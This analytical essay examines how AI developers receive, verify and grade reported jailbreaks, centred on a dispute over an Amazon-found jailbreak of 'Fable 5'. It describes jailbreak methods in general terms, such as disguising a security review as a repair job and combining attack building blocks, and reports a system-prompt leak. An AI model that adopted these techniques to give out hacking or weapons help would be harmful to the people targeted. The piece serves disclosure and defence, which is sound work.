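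Some secrecy is justified. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it lets any attacker copy it. The test questions and the details of the classifiers are also sensitive, and because fixes are often partial, an old jailbreak may still be useful to attackers. These are reasons to keep the exact prompt secret for a long time, perhaps indefinitely, but not to forbid a researcher to say, a year later, that a universal jailbreak existed and that the developer took four months to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current agreements do more for developers' reputations than for public safety, and they seem right about that.

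Secrecy agreements may also deter the people they are meant for. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report for Anthropic and earlier built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". A commenter on Hacker News called the subject of OpenAI's biological bounty "very much within my areas of interest" but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few comments are not enough to tell how many skilled people stay away, but those who do can still publish their findings on X.

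Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. Researchers could also notify governments and any other developer whose models had the same weakness. These exceptions would add little security risk for developers, provided the people who received the warnings also kept the details private.

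### Liability and safe harbour

A developer may have a legal reason to leave a report unanswered. If it acknowledges that its model gives out instructions for a weapon, and someone later uses such instructions, the victims' lawyers can show that the company knew. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though the company later retreated from that position.

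None of this shows that any developer has ignored a report because its lawyers advised it to. OpenAI's testimony is evidence that it worries about liability, as nearly every company does. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal defence, since the email still exists and a court might think worse of a company that received a warning and did nothing. The incentive probably has a smaller effect, which is to make staff reluctant to write down how serious a report is. That would still be harmful, because the reporter and other developers need that assessment.

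Finders have their own legal worries, because reporting a jailbreak means admitting to a breach of most usage policies. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who do such research in good faith and follow certain rules. Anthropic offers one in its main bug bounty. Researchers must exploit a flaw no further than necessary to prove it exists, avoid harming users and keep no data they come across. They may not demand payment as a condition of disclosure or threaten to publish irresponsibly.

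Those conditions are reasonable, but Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith. It also excludes jailbreaks from the same programme, which leaves it unclear whether someone who reports one by email has any protection.

A safe harbour for jailbreak research would need to name jailbreaks explicitly and protect researchers from lawsuits for breaking the usage policy. It should also protect their accounts, because a developer can end the research without suing by closing an account for misuse. And it should cover warnings to governments and other affected developers, or researchers will be protected when they find a jailbreak but not when they disclose it. But a company can make promises only on its own behalf, so protection from prosecutors would have to come from the law. In cases involving child abuse images, no developer's permission would help.

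### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose eventually moving most of this work from developers to an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. Its staff would accept reports all year from users and researchers, after checking who they were. They would grade each report against a standard that all the leading developers had helped to write, and outside specialists would judge whether the dangerous outputs were accurate. Staff would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help developers share fixes. When the embargo ended, they would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each company takes to fix them.

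In June 2026 such a body could have given Anthropic and the government the same information on the same day, and officials would not have had to rely on a chief executive's summary. Stanford researchers had earlier proposed a "Disclosure Coordination Center", and Myers reported in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that they were discussing a pilot with partners.

The main danger is that a clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for every major model, making it an obvious target for spies and criminals. It would also depend on developers for money while publishing figures that might embarrass them. Developers could refuse to join, and those with the weakest safeguards would have the most reason to refuse.

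FLARE-AI, a free, open-source tool built by Longpre and colleagues, is the nearest thing to a working part of this system. It produces one report for many recipients. It starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise the reporter fills in six required fields, with up to 30 available, and chooses who should receive the report. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report centrally, which avoids the problem of keeping all reports in one place.

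Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC, one possible recipient, handles a report. The report enters VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already uses for software flaws. Specialists review it and, if they think it warrants the effort, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also publish a notice and give the flaw an identifier in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

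A jailbreak that affects several developers can be reported this way, but so far the route is limited. The tool was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. CERT/CC also can't make companies respond, and six sent no statement for its 2025 notice.

### Why open intake needs filtering

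A tool that sends one report to dozens of organisations can also send all of them a worthless one. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that, without proper access controls, people could abuse the system. The experience of curl, a free program that much other software uses to transfer data over the internet, shows how quickly an open channel can fill with worthless reports.

curl used to pay for vulnerability reports, and about 15% of them turned out to be real. According to Pinggy, a software company, that share fell below 5% as people submitted reports that AI tools had written, and by mid-2025 roughly a fifth of submissions were pure fabrication. The project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several filters, which LWN, a news site for open-source software, describes. Stenberg required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports they stopped admitting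 it. Anyone Stenberg banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough, and curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

The worthless reports then largely disappeared, but the workload remained. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities back at 15–16% by April, with reports arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Ending the bounty removed the incentive to send worthless reports, while better AI models made it easier to find real flaws. Because both changes happened at about the same time, curl's case can't show how much each contributed. But in October, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reported that technology companies were still complaining of poorly researched AI-generated submissions.

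Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that AI tools had some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl received in the months before October. Most were accurate, and many included code demonstrating the problem. But they were long and repetitive, and the tools were bad at judging severity. In one October week, curl received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October. A filter that only removes false reports would have let nearly all of these through.

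curl now sorts by severity. Since 26 October it has asked people to file low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where volunteers can help, and has kept only the high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws. Stenberg worries less that someone will post a grave one by mistake, because researchers almost never understate what they have found. More than 90% of recent submissions were quickly recognisable as less than high severity.

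An AI developer could borrow the idea by handling jailbreaks inside the safety margin in a public queue and reserving its specialists for the rest. Sorting reports would be harder than it is for curl, because running demonstration code is quick, whereas judging a model's answer about a pathogen may take a biologist, so quick checks should come first. Anthropic's main bug bounty closes false reports written by AI and requires a working demonstration. It also makes researchers register test accounts under a HackerOne address and tag their requests, which helps its staff find and confirm the activity. But reporters who want to stay anonymous can't easily pass such checks, and only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept anonymous reports.

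## Checking whether a reported jailbreak is real

Once a report has passed the first filters, someone has to find out whether the jailbreak works. This involves four separate questions:

- Did the model produce the output?
- Can other people reproduce it?
- Is the content correct, and would it be useful to an attacker?
- Could an attacker get the same help from a weaker model or a public tool?

A jailbreak can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a prompt may reliably produce instructions that don't work, or correct instructions that are also in a library book. When a developer and a hacker disagree about whether something is a jailbreak, they are often applying different tests.

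### Whether the output is genuine

Shortly after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and released what was supposedly the system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak. The company had concluded that Fable 5 did not produce some of the outputs, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also found no sign in recent usage that anyone had got dangerous content past its safeguards.

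A reported output can be real but come from a different model than the reporter believes. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 hands it to the weaker Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the testing document it published at launch. A user who misses the switch may believe that Fable 5 wrote the answer. This may have happened to Pliny, though the comments that SecurityWeek reported don't mention it. A developer can usually check its logs to see which model answered if the reporter supplies the account and the time. Outsiders have only the screenshots and what the company tells them. The leaked system prompt doesn't confirm the jailbreak, because a model can reveal its instructions without giving any dangerous help, and Anthropic publishes those instructions itself.

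Part of the dispute was about the word "jailbreak". The spokesperson said a true jailbreak had to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By 30 June, Anthropic was using the word more broadly, to include minor jailbreaks. Pliny may well have had a jailbreak in this broader sense, since Anthropic accepted that the method could get a model to continue after it had refused.

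A few days later 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI that also sells a scanner for testing models, made a more specific claim. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue had worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall did not publish any outputs, the size of the catalogue or the standard for "worked". If 0DIN's testers didn't check which model had answered, some of the 11 could be successes against Opus 4.8. Others could concern subjects that Fable 5's special classifiers don't cover. Hall also blamed the shutdown on Pliny's post, whereas Anthropic and Axios traced it to Amazon's report. That mistake doesn't affect 0DIN's tests, but it is a reason to want more detail before relying on them.

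The downward trend is more informative than the figure of 11, assuming 0DIN counted the same way each time. But the fall from 130 to 11 probably overstates how much harder it has become to find a new jailbreak, because developers have had the most chance to train their models against known ones.

### How many attempts are enough

Since a real jailbreak can fail on any given try, a developer has to decide how many failures justify rejecting a report. Suppose a reporter says a technique works 30% of the time, and the developer gets ten refusals in ten tries. If the reporter is right, the chance of this is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so the developer has good reason to doubt the figure. Ten refusals would be much weaker evidence against a lower claimed rate. In general, if the claimed rate is p, the developer needs enough attempts, n, to bring (1 − p)^n below 5%.

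| Claimed success rate | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If a technique fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be about 3%, because a technique with that rate would fail every time in roughly 5% of such tests (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

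Developers should be equally careful when interpreting successes. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so they confirm that the jailbreak exists but give only a very rough estimate of how often it works.

All of this assumes the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. A classifier may return the same verdict for the same text every time, in which case 100 identical attempts provide little more evidence than one. Testers can avoid this by varying the request while keeping the technique. They should also decide beforehand when to stop, or they may stop as soon as they have the answer they wanted. UK AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise enough.

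An attempt may also fail because the model can't do the task, rather than because the safeguards stopped it. Anthropic dealt with this in its tests of Fable 5 by choosing hacking tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. Someone checking a report can similarly give the request to a version of the model without safeguards. If that version fails too, the reporter's result needs another explanation.

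### When the model has changed since the report

The developer may also have fixed the problem already. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, and a company can change a classifier without telling anyone. Anthropic's system card says that its classifiers and system prompts change on a different schedule from its models, so "Fable 5" may behave quite differently in July than it did in June.

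For example, Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocks the technique Amazon found in over 99% of cases. A researcher who tried the technique ten times after Fable 5 returned on 1 July would therefore have had at least a 90% chance of seeing ten failures. The researcher might have concluded that Amazon had made up the finding, when Anthropic had fixed the vulnerability.

A developer can avoid this confusion by saving a copy of the whole configuration when a report arrives, including the classifiers and the system prompt, and testing the report on that copy. Without it, fixing the jailbreak quickly destroys the evidence that it existed. The developer could also let a trusted outsider use the copy.

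It is unclear whether anyone independently reproduced Amazon's result before the government acted. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround. Axios had reported only that the other companies called officials, not that they had findings of their own. By the end of June this no longer mattered much, because Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 had produced the outputs and the remaining disagreement was about how much those outputs would help an attacker.

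### Answers that only look dangerous

A model that has stopped refusing may still give a useless answer, which researchers call an empty jailbreak. Early tests often counted anything other than a refusal as a success. StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark, corrected this by also grading how specific and convincing the answers were.

A jailbroken model's answer can be convincing but wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens using questions with known answers, including maths problems that they disguised as dangerous requests so that a model would refuse them. They then jailbroke the model and compared its accuracy with its normal accuracy. Accuracy fell by as much as 91%, enough to take a model from solving 90 problems out of 100 to solving about eight. This loss, which they call the jailbreak tax, had no clear relationship with a jailbreak's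 success rate, so a technique that nearly always gets an answer may still get bad ones.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the performance of more capable models just as much as that of less capable ones. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that this loss disappears as models become more capable. The earlier study used models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now far behind the frontier, so both may be right about the models they tested. The newer result is a better guide to today's models, so a developer can't dismiss a report by assuming that jailbroken models produce nonsense. But it doesn't show that their answers would be useful in practice. The newer tests include multiple-choice questions, which can show that a model has retained knowledge but not that a novice could carry out its instructions.

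Judging whether instructions for a weapon are correct takes an expert, and no expert can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers use other AI models as judges. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of safeguards by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 answers. The judge matched the human labels 89% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

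Even if the judge wrongly flags only 2.3% of harmless answers, almost everything it flags can be a false alarm when real jailbreaks are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 from a well-defended model is a genuine jailbreak. In those 1,000 answers, the judge would have about a three in four chance of catching the jailbreak, and would also flag about 23 harmless answers.

Apparent successes are worth checking twice. In its study of three Anthropic models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (2026) sent every apparent success to a panel of five AI judges and counted it only if at least four agreed. A panel removes many careless errors, but five models with similar training may all accept the same plausible mistake.

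Human labels also have limits. FAR.AI's labellers specialised in breaking models, not in chemistry or biology, and they checked whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was true. That is reasonable in a study that compares models, but a developer should have a specialist in the subject read the answer when a single report might justify switching off a model.

### What weaker models can already do

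Even correct and detailed help adds little to the danger if attackers can easily get it elsewhere. Both sides of the Fable 5 dispute seemed to accept this. Anthropic says it aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos set. The main question was therefore whether Amazon's technique gave people Mythos-level help.

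Anthropic tested this by giving other models the same work. Three less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the work Amazon reported. Anthropic then tested eight models on the one case in which Fable 5 had written code to exploit a vulnerability. All eight produced the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of the weakest.

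Anthropic chose the models, ran the tests, and had a lot to lose from a different result. It also didn't publish the prompts or the number of attempts. But a false claim would have been risky, because Anthropic was reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and either could have repeated the comparison. The comparison is fairly good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have.

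The comparison of outputs is weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, since Amazon had tried the technique only on known or planted flaws. Learning that other models can do the same easy tasks doesn't help much in judging what the technique would make possible on harder ones. The comparison therefore can't refute Fox Business's description of the workaround as opening "the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model.

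A better test would apply the technique to tasks that only the strongest models can do. One such task in Anthropic's system card is turning known crashes in the Firefox browser into a working exploit. Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, did so in 88.4% of trials without safeguards, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 scored close to 88% with Amazon's technique, the administration would have been right to worry, while a score close to 9% would support Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it did not describe a test like this one.

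The main outside support for Anthropic's position comes from Katie Moussouris, the expert it chose to review Amazon's paper. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that every capable model would respond to the same prompts, and in a later Luta Security post that other frontier models would find the same bugs.

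Moussouris's review is good evidence of what Amazon did and how a specialist regards it, but it isn't an independent replication, because she describes reading the paper, not repeating its experiments. She also wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Her prediction was half right, since Anthropic has blocked the technique, but with a new classifier that also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

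Anthropic reported that CAISI praised the old and new safeguards, but it doesn't attribute to CAISI any view on whether weaker models could match Amazon's results or whether the technique was harmless. On those points, the public has Anthropic's tests and the opinion of Moussouris and other security professionals.

### Why "none found" depends on the search

Developers also make the opposite claim, that nobody has found a universal jailbreak in a new model. The value of such a claim depends on who looked, for how long and with what tools.

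FAR.AI's leaderboard is useful here because Timm and colleagues searched several models in the same way. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which could combine into more than 100 million attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 assembled by one experienced tester. The test requests covered chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological, explosive and hacking threats. A combination had to pass two smaller rounds of testing before the team tried it on all 72 requests in a subject. It counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

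| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The models differ hugely, probably because some developers have defended theirs better than others. But the weaker models looked much worse when the expert chose the combinations. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one subject, compared with 6% of the random ones. A developer who tested Gemini with only 50 random combinations would have had about a 40% chance of finding nothing.

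Even after 1,000 random attempts have failed, up to 0.3% of the combinations could still work, by the approximation given earlier. That is 300,000 of the 100 million. The expert's 500 failures make such a high number less likely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

The automated judge could also have missed some successes. In biology it missed 33% of the genuine jailbreaks in the validation sample. If it missed that many with every technique, one that worked every time would score only 67% and would not count as universal. The judge must do better with some techniques, because the team recorded ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the older Grok 4.3. Still, a count of zero universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence in biology than in hacking, where the judge missed only 11%.

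The biggest omission was attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues left out because running them on this scale would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, which are the ones where they found nothing.

Others have found universal jailbreaks in models where this search found none. Timm and colleagues found none in GPT-5.5, although UK AISI had found one in April, which OpenAI may have fixed in the meantime. Timm and colleagues also found none in GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July, but by early August Barton-Cooper and Gleave had reported that researchers had found one. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, co-wrote both pieces, so this is not outside criticism of the leaderboard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, warns that a result of none found "is not a certificate of safety".

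Anthropic's evidence for Fable 5 has similar limits. Before the launch, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and they couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after the classifier blocked them, as real attackers can. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could go back a step, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards.

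### The argument over "universal"

On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, Xander Davies of UK AISI wrote on X that the institute had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a belief that this jailbreak led to the export controls, but noted that the Wall Street Journal had pointed to Amazon. Three weeks later, Anthropic said nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. One of these claims seems to have been wrong.

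The system card largely resolves this, because it includes UK AISI's own summary of its interim results. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it so that the model, working as an agent, sometimes carried out several steps of a malicious task. They could not get the model to complete long tasks reliably, and they were still working on the attack when it was released.

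Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak in the system card as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Many of those tasks are long, which makes them much harder to get through than single questions. If a jailbreak works 90% of the time at each step, a 20-step attack will finish without a block only about 12% of the time, although an attacker who can retry a step will do better. UK AISI's jailbreak therefore did not meet Anthropic's definition at launch. It also did not meet the definition Davies gave in an earlier talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, which requires a jailbreak to support harmful processes that take many interactions with the model. Davies's post claimed only progress towards such a jailbreak, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement.

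Under FAR.AI's definition the answer could be different. Timm and colleagues tested models only with chat questions, sometimes with fixed follow-ups, and not as agents. If UK AISI's jailbreak succeeded on at least 75% of such hacking questions, it would have counted as universal to them within hours of the first attempt. The institute did not give a success rate, so there is no way to tell. It also warned that its testing time does not measure the strength of Fable 5's safeguards and cannot be compared with the time it spent testing other models.

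Anthropic's statement on 30 June implies that the attack hadn't become universal by then, but UK AISI's summary for the system card only covers the period up to the launch. Anthropic's other claim, that every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far was minor, is harder to reconcile with that summary. UK AISI described the model's steps as "malicious", and writing exploits is on Anthropic's list of high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. The outputs may have been too basic to cause harm in practice, but showing that would require the same comparison with weaker models that Anthropic ran for Amazon's report, and Anthropic hasn't described one for this attack.

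## Grading how serious a jailbreak is

During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to grade how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic outlined one on 30 June 2026 and published a fuller draft, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a few days later. It is working on CJS with Microsoft, Google, other Glasswing partners and Amazon, whose finding started the dispute. CJS covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking.

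### How CJS works

CJS has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A reviewer determines the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes. The first two describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, and the other two describe how quickly it could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners, public hacking tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
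| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

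Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful parts, because the attacker still needs expertise. Saving time can also count as a gain. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, under the draft, a technique can be severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires.

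The capability gain axis concerns skill at hacking, while the ease of weaponisation axis concerns skill at prompting a model. A jailbreak that gives a veteran hacker something new but takes weeks of careful prompting to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines the level. Mitchell gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. Help with SQL injection, a common attack on websites' databases, is CJS-0 if it only repeats what tutorials teach.

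Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A CJS-4 jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 jailbreak if "several" means three (3^3), and 125 times as serious if it means five (5^3).

There is a reasonable case for adding scores from such different axes. The damage a jailbreak could do depends roughly on how much it helps each attacker, multiplied by how many tasks it works on and how many people can use it. If the scores are treated as logarithms, adding them is equivalent to multiplying these quantities. This also explains the rule about zero. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no extra damage however many people know about it, yet a simple sum would still give it points for being widely known. Anthropic calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit", so this reasoning supports the design but doesn't make it a calibrated formula.

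The calculated level is a minimum. Reviewers may raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising a level:

- One output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed findings.

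The restriction makes sense because a developer usually has more reason to understate a problem than to exaggerate it. But reviewers can then correct only scores that are too low, not those that are too high. Suppose the other three axes also run from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that barely improves on existing tools, but is broad, easy to use and public, would get 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 out of 16. One that gives expert-level help with a single vulnerability, takes a lot of work and remains secret might get 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. Reviewers could raise the second score but not lower the first.

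### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the same model behaviour can get different grades. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used by many Java programs, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had found the flaw, the capability gain would have been large, because no other tool could find it then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find it provides no gain and is graded CJS-0.

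The 2021 version also shows why reviewers need to be able to raise a level. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth because it works on a single vulnerability, so its total score might be low. But a vulnerability in so much of the world's software would be an emergency, and the first reason on Anthropic's list covers it.

A CJS level therefore needs a date. Reviewers can't lower a level at their discretion, but recalculating it can produce a lower one once other tools have caught up. The industry faced the same problem when setting the thresholds at which a whole model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that today's advanced hacking abilities may become commonplace. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the choice of baseline "an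 open question".

It is especially unclear how to count other companies' models. Anthropic includes them among an attacker's existing tools. This makes sense for a single developer, because blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere achieves little, but it lets the developer with the weakest safeguards set the standard for everyone. Grok 4.5, for example, was easy to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. If all the help a jailbroken Grok gives counts as widely available, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-defended model scores zero.

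The problem is worse when one technique works on every leading model. Each developer could claim that its own model added nothing because the others give the same help, even though no attacker could get that help before the technique appeared. A fair baseline would exclude help that an attacker can get only by using the same jailbreak on another model.

### Scoring the Amazon finding twice

According to Anthropic, weaker models matched everything Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. If so, the capability gain is 0, which is enough to rate the finding CJS-0.

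This is true even though the model did something that Anthropic wants to block. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories, and Amazon's finding involves three of them. Fixing known flaws is benign, finding flaws that other models can also find is low-risk, and writing exploits is high-risk. The fourth category, prohibited use, includes ransomware and other malware. But the CJS rating is based on what the attacker gains, so a jailbreak can get a model to do something high-risk and still be CJS-0.

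Now suppose the administration was right and the technique gave people hacking abilities that only the Mythos models had. The capability gain would be 4, and the reviewer would have to score the other axes:

- **Breadth.** The score would be above 0, because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. Amazon tried it only on known or planted flaws, so the right score is hard to judge.
- **Ease of weaponisation.** The prompts took little skill, since the researchers simply presented a security review as a repair job. But they then needed several manual steps to turn the output into working scripts.
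- **Discoverability.** On 11 June only Amazon, Anthropic and some officials are known to have had the details, and a secret kept by a trusted reporter scores 0. Yet a passage quoted by Willison describes finding, fixing and testing as a loop that "defenders run every day". If so, the technique might as well have been public, which earns the full score.

If each axis runs from 0 to 4, a reviewer who scored the last three low could give the finding 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 points, and one who scored them high could give it 4 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 14. The totals are far apart, but neither is close to CJS-0, because capability gain determines whether the finding is trivial.

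Some of the arguments made in Anthropic's defence would count against it if the gain were real. The more ordinary the prompts were, the more easily an attacker could find them. Katie Moussouris claimed that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but the lack of a fix is one of the reasons for raising the severity level.

A capability gain of 1 is the most awkward case, and no other single point on the scale matters as much. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts the weaker models needed. If Haiku 4.5 needed 50 attempts to write what Fable 5 wrote in one, a reviewer could reasonably award a point for the time saved. That point would move the finding from CJS-0 to a total between 3 and 11, depending on the other axes.

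Officials would probably not have accepted a CJS score of zero in June, but with CJS both sides would have known to test whether Amazon's technique worked on tasks that weaker models fail.

### How other scales divide the problem

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, four days before Anthropic's outline. They overlap with CJS but not completely.

| CNAS axis | From least to most serious | Nearest CJS axis |
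|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt; many prompts in one subject; many prompts in several subjects | Breadth |
| Depth | A single exchange; a longer conversation; a long task that the model carries out as an agent | None, though ease of weaponisation overlaps with it |
| Unlocks | Minor or already available help; help with severe harm that was otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team can use it; less capable groups share methods; someone publishes the technique; someone publishes the exact prompt | Discoverability |

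Depth is the most useful axis that CNAS adds. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 went from single questions to several steps of a malicious task in about two days, a big change in what an attacker could do. A reviewer using the CNAS axes could record that change directly, while one using CJS would have to reflect it in breadth or ease of weaponisation. CNAS also counts a jailbreak as more serious if it works in several subjects, such as hacking and biology, whereas CJS considers only hacking.

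CJS is better at producing a severity grade, because CNAS provides no scores and no rule for combining its four axes. Two people could agree on all four and still disagree about whether a jailbreak was an emergency. The "Unlocks" axis also puts minor help at the same end as help that is dangerous but already available. But CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the grading, after reproducing the attack and trying it on models from across the industry, so the crucial comparison with other models would not depend on the developer.

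*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, the bug bounty programme that tested its catalogue of jailbreaks on Fable 5, scores a jailbreak from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors it affects, how flexible it is across subjects and how dangerous the outputs are. Affecting more vendors raises this score but could lower a CJS level, because an attacker who can get the same help from other models gains less from this one. The two jailbreaks in the CERT Coordination Center's 2025 notice would score well on the number of models and vendors affected. If they had unblocked hacking help, each company might have graded them CJS-0 on the grounds that the other companies' models gave the same help. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and CJS for deciding whether to withdraw one model.

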